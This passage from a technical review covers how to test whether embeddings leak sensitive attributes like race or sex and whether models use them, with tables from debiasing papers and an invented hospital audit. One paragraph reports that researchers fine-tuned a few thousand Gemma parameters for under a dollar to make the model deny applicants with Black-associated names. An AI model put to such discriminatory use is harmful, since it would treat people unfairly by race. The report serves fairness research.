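Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Adversaries*, found a case where debiasing increased the separation between racial groups. They trained networks on the COMPAS criminal records to predict reoffending, then plotted the last hidden layer for people in the test set, coloured by race. The groups were slightly separated for an ordinary network and clearly separated for one trained with gradient reversal to remove race. To check this, they trained a new one-layer classifier to predict race from each embedding, and the table gives the AUROCs.

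| Network | Plot | Adversary used in training | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Slight separation | – | 0.71 |
| Gradient reversal | Clear separation | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Their full method | Described as fixed | Not reported | Not reported |

The adversary's score of 0.44 would have suggested that race was gone, while the plot correctly indicated that it had become easier to recover.

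Gradient reversal can have this effect because it rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong rather than uncertain. Suppose the sensitive attribute A is either +1 or −1, the embedding is a single number, and the adversary predicts +1 when that number is positive and −1 when it is negative. If the encoder outputs −A for everyone, the adversary is always wrong, yet the embedding determines A perfectly. Delobelle and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the encoder may learn to predict the attribute. Alvi and colleagues avoided this incentive by training their network towards equal probabilities.

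The full method in *Ethical Adversaries* also adds training records altered to make a classifier fail. Delobelle and colleagues say this solved the problem, but their only direct evidence about the embedding is a third plot, which seems to show no separation. They had used a new classifier to confirm the separation in an earlier plot, and the third plot needed that check even more.

### A procedure for using plots

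1. **Probe first.** Probe scores are the main evidence about leakage, whatever the plots look like.
2. **Plot each embedding before and after the removal.** Include the embeddings that the removal did not target. Use the same people each time, chosen at random, with one input per person and equal numbers from each group.
3. **Vary the perplexity and the random seed.** Perplexities of 5, 30 and 100 would cover a useful range. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) suggests combining many runs, and slightly perturbing the data between them, to help distinguish stable patterns from artefacts. A plot with shuffled colours shows how much separation to expect by chance.
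4. **Make a separate plot for each outcome, coloured by the attribute.** A plot of everyone can look partly separated just because the outcome and the attribute are associated.
5. **Follow up separation, and draw no conclusion from its absence.** If the colours separate but the probes scored near chance, the probes probably missed something, and stronger ones are worth training. If the colours mix, the most this suggests is that near neighbours often belong to different groups. A nearest-neighbour probe on the full embedding measures that directly.

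## Testing whether the recoverable attribute affects decisions

Claims of invariance often confuse whether the attribute can be recovered from an embedding with whether the model's decisions depend on it. Suppose an embedding consists of the attribute and an exam score, and a classifier gives the attribute a weight of zero. A probe can recover the attribute perfectly, but changing the attribute would not change any decision.

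Low leakage does limit how unequal the decisions can be, because a yes-or-no decision can itself serve as a probe. Guess that everyone who receives a yes belongs to group 1 and everyone else to group 2. The balanced accuracy of this guess is

½ [P(yes | group 1) + P(no | group 2)] = ½ (1 + gap),

where the gap is the rate of yes decisions in group 1 minus the rate in group 2. If the best possible probe on the embedding has a balanced accuracy of β, no classifier that uses only this embedding can have a gap above 2β − 1. With β at 55 percent, the limit is 10 points. With β at 99 percent it is 98 points, and the actual gap could be anything from there down to zero. High leakage therefore reveals little about any particular classifier. The limit also requires the best possible probe, and researchers can't be sure they have found it.

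### Three ways to test for use

The most direct test compares error rates between groups at the decision threshold the model will use. A common summary is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any combination of group and outcome. These figures measure disparities but don't identify their cause. Error rates may differ because one group's images are blurrier or its labels are less reliable, and Parikh and colleagues argue that the attribute's decodability doesn't by itself explain such disparities.

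Another test removes the attribute's direction from the embedding, keeps the classifier fixed and measures the change in its output. *Amnesic Probing* used this approach for grammatical properties. If a linear classifier's score is w·z + b and we remove a direction d of length 1, the score changes by

−(w·d)(d·z).

When w is perpendicular to d, no score changes, however well d predicts the attribute.

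But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the attribute. Suppose the attribute A is +1 or −1, and two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, each equal A plus independent noise, with variance ¼ in z₁ and 1 in z₂. The best linear probe weights them 4 to 1. Removing that direction turns z₂ into (16z₂ − 4z₁)/17, whose group averages are ±0.71 instead of ±1. A classifier that relies on z₂ keeps 71 percent of its average difference between groups. LEACE is a better choice for this test because it makes the group averages equal.

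Erasing an attribute can also lower accuracy by removing other information the model needs. Ageing and glaucoma both alter the optic disc, for example, so erasing age from a retinal model may also erase signs of disease. To distinguish this overlap from the use of age as a shortcut, *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) pairs each patient with a healthy person of similar age, then retrains the classifier and repeats the erasure. Age no longer predicts the diagnosis among the pairs, so a loss of accuracy that came only from the shortcut should disappear. On the PAPILA collection of retinal photographs, erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC for glaucoma by 0.03 to 0.09 in three models. The loss disappeared in 79 matched pairs, which points to a shortcut. In two other tasks, detecting heart enlargement and detecting glaucoma in a larger collection, some models still showed a small loss after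 matching on age, and this loss disappeared only after matching on sex as well.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) describes a graded version of the removal test. It uses gradient reversal to train models that encode the attribute to different degrees, then checks whether fairness changes with the degree of encoding. It concludes that how strongly a model encodes the attribute is a poor measure of how much the model uses it.

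Finally, researchers can change the attribute in the input, for example by swapping the name on a job application. This isolates the effect of the name but leaves other clues to the attribute, such as a postcode, unchanged. Researchers also can't simply swap a patient's sex in an X-ray. The result may also depend on how the task is presented. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety-trained language models suppress stereotypes more on tasks that resemble a bias test than on other tasks.

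### Similar leakage, different decisions

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed mainly in their training data. One task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. One training set was skewed, with 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. The other was roughly balanced. They did the same for sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. They then used a logistic regression to predict gender or sex from the last layer before the output.

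| Images and network | Probe AUROC, balanced training | Probe AUROC, skewed training | Worst-group accuracy, skewed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 20.8% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 17.2% |
| X-rays, ResNet50 | 0.909 | 0.924 | 25.9% |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.758 | 0.877 | 34.6% |

Worst-group accuracy was substantially higher with balanced training, but in three of the four pairs the probe scored almost the same. In those pairs, a leakage test would have missed the difference in accuracy for groups such as blond men. Only the InceptionV3 networks for X-rays showed clearly less leakage after balanced training.

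Removing the probe's direction also failed as a test here, because it barely changed the predictions of even the skewed networks, whose errors strongly suggest that they relied on gender or sex. Achara and colleagues suggest that this reliance is spread over more than one linear direction.

The OSCAR test compares which image regions matter to a network trained on skewed data, a network trained on balanced data, and a gender classifier. It measures how closely the skewed network's ranking of regions matches the gender classifier's, beyond what the balanced network's ranking explains. For ResNet50 on faces, this partial correlation was about 0.96, and it became negative as the training data approached balance. The method needs roughly aligned images and a balanced network as a reference, and that reference network may itself use some shortcuts.

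Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared leakage with error rates across eight training methods. The models classified the sentiment of tweets, with dialect as the sensitive attribute, and predicted professions from biographies, with gender as the attribute. The gap in the table is the difference between groups in the share of each class that the model labels correctly, combined over classes as a root mean square.

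| Method | Tweets, leakage | Tweets, gap | Biographies, leakage | Biographies, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| FairBatch (resamples the training data) | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Gate (gives the model the attribute) | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive training to mix the groups | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

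Gate adds the attribute to the embedding and balances the training data. The attribute is fully recoverable from the embedding, yet Gate cut the gap between groups on tweets by three quarters. The contrastive method made the attribute least recoverable on both tasks, but its gap on biographies was slightly larger than with no mitigation.

The 11.9-point gap on tweets shows that decisions can be unequal even when little information about the group leaks. The test set is balanced, so if the model leans towards "happy" for one group in both classes, as the skewed training data would encourage, a gap of that size means that someone could guess the group correctly 54 to 56 percent of the time from the model's predictions alone. The attacker did no better, scoring 54.2 percent.

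Shen and colleagues also report that the correlation between low leakage and small gaps was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. These correlations deserve less weight than the individual cases because they rest on random draws from distributions fitted to five runs per method, and a different choice of methods could easily change them. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) had already reported the broader pattern in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. They trained about 3,000 models and found that mitigation could reduce bias in the results while sensitive information remained in the embedding.

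### When removal helps

Removing an attribute can still make decisions fairer. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase age, race and sex from chest X-ray embeddings, then retrained small neural networks on them. They measured how often the networks misclassified patients with disease as healthy. Before erasure, this rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group when the networks used BiomedCLIP embeddings. Erasure reduced the difference to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO embeddings, the difference fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. A neural probe could still predict age from the erased RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for BiomedCLIP, which may explain why RAD-DINO improved less.

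The same experiment gave a different result for sex. A neural probe recovered it from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.998 before the erasure and 0.994 after, but the gap between men and women was near zero throughout.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing a sensitive attribute cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. They divide the input into features caused by the condition, such as the pixels of a skin lesion, and features caused by the attribute, such as skin tone. They call removal effective if it takes out attribute information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it loses nothing useful on the test data. The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps only what helps predict the label, so removal can be effective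 only if skin tone helps predict the label in the training data. If the test data have the same distribution, skin tone helps there too, and removing it loses useful information.

The assumption about ordinary training is doubtful. Achara and colleagues balanced their X-ray training data exactly, so sex alone did not predict the label, but sex remained easy to recover. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption, because discarding information cannot raise the best achievable accuracy on data like the training data.

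Jones and colleagues tested the effect of removing the attribute in 660 training runs on five collections of medical images. When the training and test data matched, adversarial removal left each group's accuracy about the same or lower. They then introduced a bias against one group into the training data and tested on data without it. Removal helped the disadvantaged group when they had created the bias by altering its images and the attribute was easy to predict from an image. It gave little benefit when they had dropped some of the group's cases or changed its labels, and it did substantial harm when the attribute was hard to predict. Developers would therefore need to know the source of the bias before expecting removal to improve accuracy.

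### Mortgage decisions by a language model

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested both the decisions and the internal representations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model with 48 layers. They wrote 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and location, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The model had to approve or deny each application.

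The model approved 27.27 percent of applications with White-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 favouring the Black-associated name.

The researchers took the model's internal vector at the last position of each prompt and averaged the difference between the paired applications. The length of this average difference grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. But it was only about 1 percent of the full vector's length both at layer 24, where the growth began, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Much of the growth may therefore be due to the full vectors getting longer.

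To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the vectors of 32 approved applications with White-associated names. Adding it at 40 times its normal size in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials, but adding it in early or late layers had little effect. Subtracting it from the vectors of denied applications with Black-associated names produced few approvals. The difference from layer 46, added at layer 24 at 10 times its normal size, reversed every approval.

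This test shows that the internal difference can affect the model's decisions, but not that it does in normal use. The difference is about 1 percent as large as the vector, and the test added 40 times that difference, so the addition was about 40 percent as large as the vector. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with differences between names of the same race, which reversed far fewer decisions. However, those differences were also much smaller, so random vectors of equal length would have been a fairer comparison. Swapping the names gives better evidence about normal use, and it changed very few decisions.

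The middle layers were also important only in Gemma. Qwen2.5-14B responded in its later layers, mainly for applications with Black-associated names, and Llama-3.1-8B gave no reliable reversals. Both models made equally fair decisions on the original applications.

### The case for removing the attribute anyway

The best reason to remove an attribute that a model doesn't use is that other people may use the embedding. Someone can train a probe on it to infer race or gender. A new classifier may also rely on information that the old one didn't use, as happened when Orgad and colleagues retrained only the final layer of their occupation model.

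*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that rules on using personal information can differ between pricing and other calculations, so a shared embedding can pass an attribute to a model that isn't allowed to use it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models internally associated pictures of florists and nurses with women but sometimes answered "male". A system that takes the embedding as input skips the stage that produces these answers. Sharma found that fine-tuning a retinal model on PAPILA left its AUROC unchanged but nearly doubled how strongly its glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes.

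Tripathy and Buckmann also spent less than a dollar to make a fair model discriminate. They trained 5,888 of Gemma's 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs of applications so that the model would deny those with Black-associated names. Erasing race from one layer might not have prevented this, since the names were still in the prompt.

The argument is convincing for embeddings that developers share or reuse. An embedding that leaks almost nothing about the sensitive attribute limits the gap between groups for every classifier that uses only that embedding on similar data, whereas equal error rates describe a single classifier. The argument is much weaker when the embedding stays inside one system or when recipients already have the original inputs.

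### Matching the test to the purpose

The decisive test depends on what the developers want to prevent. Privacy alone can require two tests, one for whether an attacker can infer a patient's demographics from an embedding and another for whether an attacker can tell that the patient was in the training data. Askari and Golnari found that how strongly an embedding encoded demographics did not predict the second risk, and that erasing demographics did not reduce it.

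| Purpose | Decisive test |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy for every group in one system | Group error rates on data like that in use, at the threshold in use |
| The same decision for otherwise identical applications | Changing the attribute in the input, across varied prompts or forms |
| Finding out whether a gap comes from a shortcut | Removing the attribute and comparing matched cases, with a shuffled-label control |
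| Stopping recipients from inferring the attribute | The strongest available probes on everything the recipients get |
| Safe reuse for new tasks | Probes on the shared embedding, then group error rates for each new classifier |
| Hiding who was in the training data | A membership attack on the finished model |

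## Reducing leakage across the whole model and stating the result

Developers who find the attribute in a second embedding can erase it at the last point before release or a decision, erase it at every layer, train adversaries against several embeddings, delete the branch that holds it, or restrict access to that branch. The choice depends mainly on which embeddings other people and later classifiers will receive.

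### Erasing at the last point

One edit is enough if everything that follows uses only the edited vector. The edit therefore works best just before the embedding leaves the organisation or reaches the final classifier, where no later layer can rebuild the attribute and no skip connection can bypass the edit.

*LEACE* tests this with a logistic regression that predicts profession from BERT's last-layer embeddings of biographies. Erasing gender from the embeddings lowered accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap widened to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement. This is probably because the edit equalises the two groups' average embeddings overall but not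 within each profession.

If recipients will get two embeddings of each person, fitting one edit to both is better because it can preserve more of the data. In the earlier pair, u is noise with standard deviation 10 and v = u + A. LEACE fitted to v alone must replace that single number with its average, 0, which is an average squared change of 101. When LEACE is fitted to the pair, it predicts A as v − u and subtracts that from v, so the average squared change is only 1. Both approaches leave the joined vector linearly guarded.

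In a language model, the last point before a decision is the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next word. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) edits the logits because interventions on hidden layers made text generation collapse. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that editing neurons in lower layers reduced bias less than editing the final layer. Both papers measure bias in the model's answers, not leakage. Editing the logits does not change the hidden states, so it offers no protection if someone exports them.

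### Erasing at every layer

Editing every layer makes sense when users can read any of them, or when the aim is to stop the model itself from using the attribute. Belrose and colleagues call their version concept scrubbing:

1. Fit LEACE to the vectors that enter the first layer.
2. Apply the edit and run the edited vectors through that layer.
3. Fit a new edit to the vectors that come out, and continue in this way to the last layer.

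They tested it by removing part-of-speech information from seven language models. The table shows how well each model predicted text afterwards, measured in bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column is for a baseline that uses only how common each word or word fragment is.

| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | Concept scrubbing | Frequencies only |
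|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing part of speech severely damaged the models' predictions, and three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than the frequency baseline. Removing random directions did little damage, so most of the damage comes from losing part of speech, which a model needs for predicting the next word. Removing gender or race should do less damage, but Belrose and colleagues did not test either this way, and they call for experiments on narrower concepts. SAL, an older linear method, did more damage than LEACE in all seven models.

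Leakage also depends on where the edit is applied. Belrose and colleagues applied it to each block's input just after normalisation, a rescaling step. In LLaMA and Pythia, the skip connection branches off before normalisation, so it carries an unedited copy of the vector forward. Each block therefore receives edited input, but anyone who stores the raw hidden states would have to edit those too.

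*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubbed syntax from translation and parsing models, then ran a linear probe on the encoder's final layer to confirm the removal. It also tested word-for-word translation, which doesn't need syntax, and found only a slight drop in performance. A developer who scrubs gender could likewise probe for it at the end of the network and measure performance on a task unrelated to gender.

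### Adversaries on several layers

Training against an adversary at the end of a network may leave the earlier layers mostly unchanged. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured how much each layer's embeddings changed in 190 standard fine-tuning runs. In 189 of them, the change increased towards the output. On average, the final layer accounted for 98 percent of the measured change in GPT-2 and 41 percent in BERT. None of the runs used adversarial debiasing, so these results are a reason to probe the earlier layers but don't prove that they still leak.

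*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) trains against bias at every layer without using demographic labels. A detector at each layer predicts from the embedding whether the main model will classify the text correctly. If the detector can do this without being given the task, the main model is probably relying on a simple shortcut. The method marks such texts as biased, along with any that the main model gets wrong. A second classifier at each layer then learns to tell marked texts from unmarked ones, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to produce embeddings that make this difficult.

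The table shows results for predicting tweet sentiment. The gap is the difference between two dialect groups in the share of each class that the model labels correctly.

| Version | Gap, BERT | Gap, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.243 | 0.261 |
| MABR, all layers | 0.137 | 0.126 |
| Without layers 1–5 | 0.140 | 0.152 |
| Without layers 6–9 | 0.142 | 0.148 |
| Without layers 10–12 | 0.142 | 0.158 |
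| Without multi-layer detection | 0.145 | 0.162 |

Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points for BERT and 1.6 for RoBERTa. In RoBERTa, leaving out any one group of layers removed most of the benefit of multi-layer detection, so the lower layers mattered almost as much as the upper ones. For BERT, the differences were at most 0.008, which may be noise, since the figures are averages of five runs and Yin and colleagues don't report the spread.

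The MABR results measure the model's decisions rather than leakage, because Yin and colleagues never trained a probe to predict dialect or gender from any layer. The classifiers that gradient reversal was meant to make fail also stayed quite accurate in the early layers.

To reduce leakage, the adversaries should predict the sensitive attribute itself. At least one should receive all the released embeddings joined, because separate adversaries can miss information that two embeddings reveal only in combination. Adding adversaries to a single embedding doesn't solve this problem. *EMO-Debias* (2025), which studies emotion recognition from speech, describes a method with three adversaries and a penalty that pushes them to pick up different information. All three receive the same embedding, so they don't push the model to remove the attribute from any other embedding.

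### Deleting or restricting a branch

Deleting a branch is the simplest remedy and needs no assumptions about attackers, as long as the release contains no copy of it. It is the natural choice when the branch served only to draw the attribute away from the main embedding.

Sometimes a system needs both the original and the debiased version of a model. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (Kumar, Lesota and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search engine that should ignore gender for "how to become CEO?" but not for "earliest pregnancy symptoms". The method adds small removable modules, called adapters, to a frozen language model. One adapter handles the task, and a fusion layer combines its output with those of the debiasing adapters. With BERT, attackers predicted gender from biographies with 67.8 percent balanced accuracy when the model had only an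 ordinary task adapter and 58.9 percent with the full system. For race, inferred from the dialect of tweets, the figures were 95.9 and 73.5 percent.

Anyone who can switch off the debiasing adapters can get the original embedding back, so the adapters protect the attribute only if the system's operator restricts who can switch them off. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* recommends access restrictions and data use agreements when linear edits can't stop the attackers a data holder worries about. These controls limit who can exploit the leakage but don't reduce it, so they can't support a claim of invariance.

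### An invented audit

The hospital, model and figures in this example are invented. A hospital has a model that turns each chest X-ray into two embeddings, one for diagnosis and one for image quality. Both come directly from a shared encoder, and a pneumonia classifier uses both. The hospital wants to share the embeddings with research partners without revealing patients' sex, so its developers have trained the model further with an adversary on the diagnosis embedding.

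The auditors test their probes on 2,000 patients who were absent from all training. Half are women, and 20 percent of each sex have pneumonia, so the diagnosis does not help predict sex. They train logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks as probes on other patients and choose the best one on a validation set. Probes trained on shuffled labels have AUROCs close to 0.50. The table shows the AUROCs for predicting sex.

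| Embedding | Before debiasing | After debiasing | Retrained without debiasing, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.90 | 0.52 | – |
| Quality | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Both joined | 0.91 | 0.85 | – |

The diagnosis embedding would pass a test on its own. With 1,000 patients of each sex, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about

√(2,001 / (12 × 1,000 × 1,000)) = 0.013,

so the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.49 to 0.55. But partners would get both embeddings, and from the pair the AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.85.

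The quality embedding's AUROC for sex rose by 0.22 after debiasing, whereas persistence would have left it about the same. Further training alone might have caused this rise, so the auditors also retrained the model from the same starting weights, on the same data and for the same number of steps, but without the adversary (last column). Samanta and colleagues matched their training runs in the same way. None of the five retrained models came near 0.83. Recovery is not a plausible explanation either, because the model doesn't compute the quality embedding from the diagnosis embedding.

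The result from one debiased model could still be due to chance, so the auditors repeat the debiasing with four more seeds and get between 0.79 and 0.86 for the quality embedding. All five debiased models score above all five controls. If debiasing made no difference, the chance of that ordering would be 1 in 252. This supports relocation. A likely cause is that the pneumonia classifier uses both embeddings, so training could replace the information the adversary removed by extracting it through the quality branch.

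The hospital then deletes the quality embedding from the release and replaces it with a yes-or-no flag, because the partners only need to know whether an image is usable. Access restrictions would be weak because the partners are outside the hospital, and a linear edit would leave the neural networks largely unaffected. An adversary on the joined embeddings might work, but it would require another round of training and testing. A new pneumonia classifier trained on the revised release has an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.88 when both embeddings were available.

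The auditors measure again, training new probes on exactly what the partners will get:

| Test patients | AUROC for sex | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.54 | 0.51–0.57 |
| 400 with pneumonia | 0.57 | 0.51–0.63 |
| 1,600 without pneumonia | 0.54 | 0.51–0.57 |

The flag adds a little leakage, and all three intervals exclude 0.50, so some information about sex remains. The hospital also still has the quality embedding, and a probe on it would still score 0.83.

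If the hospital had chosen a linear edit, the auditors would also have needed to fit the edit and train the probes on different patients, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* does. As a control, they would have needed to try removing as many random directions as the edit removed, as *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) does.

### Wording the claim

Published descriptions of debiasing methods often overstate what the methods achieve. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes standard information sheets for bias mitigation methods and includes 24 examples. Its sheet for adversarial debiasing says that the method produces a fair classifier because "the predictions cannot carry any group discrimination information that the adversary can exploit". This claim covers only that adversary, and a new classifier may exploit information the adversary missed.

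A claim about leakage should name the embedding, the attribute, the population and the families of probes used. It should also give the uncertainty and say whether the test compared people with the same outcome. The hospital could word its claim in three ways, from weakest to strongest.

The weakest reports what happened in one test:

> The best of our logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks predicted recorded sex from the released diagnosis embedding and quality flag with an AUROC of 0.54 (95 percent interval 0.51 to 0.57) among 2,000 patients of this hospital who were absent from training. The AUROC was 0.57 (0.51 to 0.63) among patients with pneumonia and 0.54 (0.51 to 0.57) among those without it.

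This needs only new probes, new patients and intervals, so the audit supports it. The intervals should come from resampling patients, not images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* resamples the test patients 1,000 times but notes that this omits variation from retraining the probes. Small groups also produce high scores by chance, so the paper shuffled labels to set the score above which an attack counts as real leakage. That threshold was 0.578 for its chest X-rays, where one combination of diagnosis and treatment was rare, and 0.523 for its much larger set of celebrity photographs.

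A stronger wording sets a limit for a class of attackers:

> For patients of this hospital, logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks of the sizes we tested cannot predict recorded sex from the released diagnosis embedding and quality flag with an AUROC above 0.60, either overall or among patients with the same diagnosis (95 percent confidence).

Here the upper end of every interval must be below 0.60, and the result should hold when the auditors retrain the probes with new seeds and more data. The audit does not meet the first requirement because the interval for patients with pneumonia reaches 0.63. If the estimate stayed at 0.57, the auditors would need a little over 1,400 such patients instead of 400 to bring the upper end below 0.60. To extend the claim to other hospitals, they would need to train and test new probes on patients from those hospitals.

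This is about the strongest claim that tests of current removal methods can support. Parikh and colleagues call even their best results approximate invariance and advise readers to keep the remaining dependence in mind.

The strongest wording covers every possible probe:

> If the data satisfy the stated assumptions, then among this hospital's patients with the same diagnosis, the released diagnosis embedding and quality flag are independent of recorded sex, so no predictor can infer recorded sex from them better than chance.

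Probing cannot establish that the release is independent of sex. That requires a mathematical proof that the removal method achieves independence, and evidence that the hospital's data meet the proof's conditions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives functions that erase an attribute perfectly, but only under particular conditions on the data. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can defeat every nonlinear attacker while preserving the rest of the embedding, unless the developers know in detail how the data arose. They point out that an embedding could in principle hold the attribute in encrypted form, which no feasible probe would find. In this audit, the hospital can rule out the strongest wording without any theory, because its own probes predicted sex better than chance among patients with the same diagnosis.
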